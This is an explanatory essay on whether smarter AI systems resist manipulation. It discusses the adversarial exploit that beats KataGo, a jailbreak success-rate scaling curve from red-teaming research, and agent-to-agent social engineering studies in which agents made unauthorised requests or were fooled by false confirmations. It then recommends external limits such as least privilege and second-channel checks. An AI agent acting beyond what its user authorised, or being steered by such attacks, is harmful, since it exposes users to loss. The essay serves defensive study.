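Studies of people compare them only with one another. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky places the "village idiot" and Einstein close together on the scale of possible intelligence. If he is right, we can infer little about AI systems far more intelligent than people from a weak relationship between intelligence and resistance to deception and manipulation among people.

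An advantage that is easy to miss among people could give a far more able AI system almost complete protection. Suppose each standard deviation of ability cuts the odds of falling for a scam by 20%. If an average person has a 50% chance of falling for it, someone two standard deviations higher still has a 39% chance. A system 20 standard deviations higher would have a chance of about 1%, if ability can be meaningfully measured that far beyond the human range.

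AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives evidence that the human range is large compared with the space below it, but does not consider how much space lies above. Progress in games doesn't settle the matter. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) cites Katja Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs, however, took only six months to go from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating a world champion.

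The calculation also assumes that the trend continues and that capability lies on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* identifies the second assumption in many predictions about AI. But a system could be far better than any person at mathematics and worse than most people at recognising who is giving it orders.

KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, is a real example of such uneven ability. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to exploit it, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the attacking program won 97% of their games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes one method, which was to get KataGo to build a circular group of stones that the opponent could capture. According to Scientific American, the attacking programs were otherwise so weak that human amateurs could beat them, and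 people could learn their tricks. The attack also worked on two other Go programs.

Language models are much more general than Go programs, so they may not have such glaring gaps. In a 2023 article, FAR.AI acknowledged that KataGo's weakness may be a kind of incompetence, since KataGo struggles with positions that need careful counting, and that truly capable systems may lose such weaknesses. FAR.AI's subjective guesses were a 35% chance that nobody ever solves the problem and a 20% chance that someone solves it before AI transforms the world.

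### When attackers improve too

The best evidence that capability brings resistance comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They paired weak and strong attackers with weak and strong targets in more than 600 combinations, and counted how often the attacker could jailbreak the target within 25 attempts. More capable models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. Their typical curve is:

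logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(A) − logit(T)] − 0.79

Here A and T are the attacker's and target's scores, as proportions, on a general knowledge and reasoning test, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). If both score 90%, the attacker succeeds about 31% of the time. Raising only the target's score to 95% reduces this to 11%, while raising only the attacker's score to 95% increases it to 62%.

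On this curve, human attackers will succeed less often as models improve. But if attackers use AI that improves as fast as the targets, the success rate will stay at about 31%. The rate will rise against a company that keeps using an old model while attackers switch to newer ones.

The curve doesn't account for specialised training of the attacker or the target. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train a weak model to be a strong attacker, and Franco's presumably weaker attackers had some success against Claude. The curve also describes jailbreaks, so it may not apply to scams.

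### Checks that do not rely on the target's judgement

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human employee. It still recommends limits outside the model, like those that companies put on customer-support staff. A company knows that customers will sometimes lie successfully to its staff, so its software caps the refunds staff can give, which limits the loss even when an employee is fooled.

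David C favours giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A receptionist who speaks to every visitor doesn't need a key to the safe. Similarly, under this rule, an assistant reading email from strangers would be unable to send out private files, whatever the emails contained.

Confirming who sent a request, or that its claims are true, doesn't establish that the user has permitted it. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, gives the example of an agent whose user has authorised it to draft an event brief. Another agent, whose identity is genuine, says the brief has been checked and asks for it to be published. Knowing who is asking doesn't show that the brief is accurate or that the user wants it published. When the other agent invoked an earlier, limited agreement to cooperate, a small model's rate of unauthorised requests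 rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. Software outside the model can compare each request with what the user has allowed and block any that go beyond it, much as a bank can require a second person to approve a payment.

Independent confirmation matters too, but He et al. found that AI agents checked only about 14.5% of the points they could have verified. Scams succeeded much more often when agents had no way to check. When a scammer's accomplice answered an agent's enquiry, the false confirmation made the agent more confident.

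In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents recognised a manipulative email and refused to act on it, but they could check identities only through platforms that an attacker might have compromised. The SEC had a similar problem when it got Madoff's trading records from Madoff himself. Boots draws on FBI advice to confirm sensitive requests through a second channel, such as a call to a number already on file.

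A human approver helps only if she checks something other than the AI agent's account. A manager who approves an invoice after reading only the agent's summary will probably miss whatever the agent missed, as happens with investors who rely on one another's checks.

These checks take time, and strict limits can block useful work. They protect better against harmful actions than against false beliefs. An agent that reads a fabricated study and repeats its findings has done nothing its user forbade, so no permission check will stop it, and someone still has to find out where the data came from.
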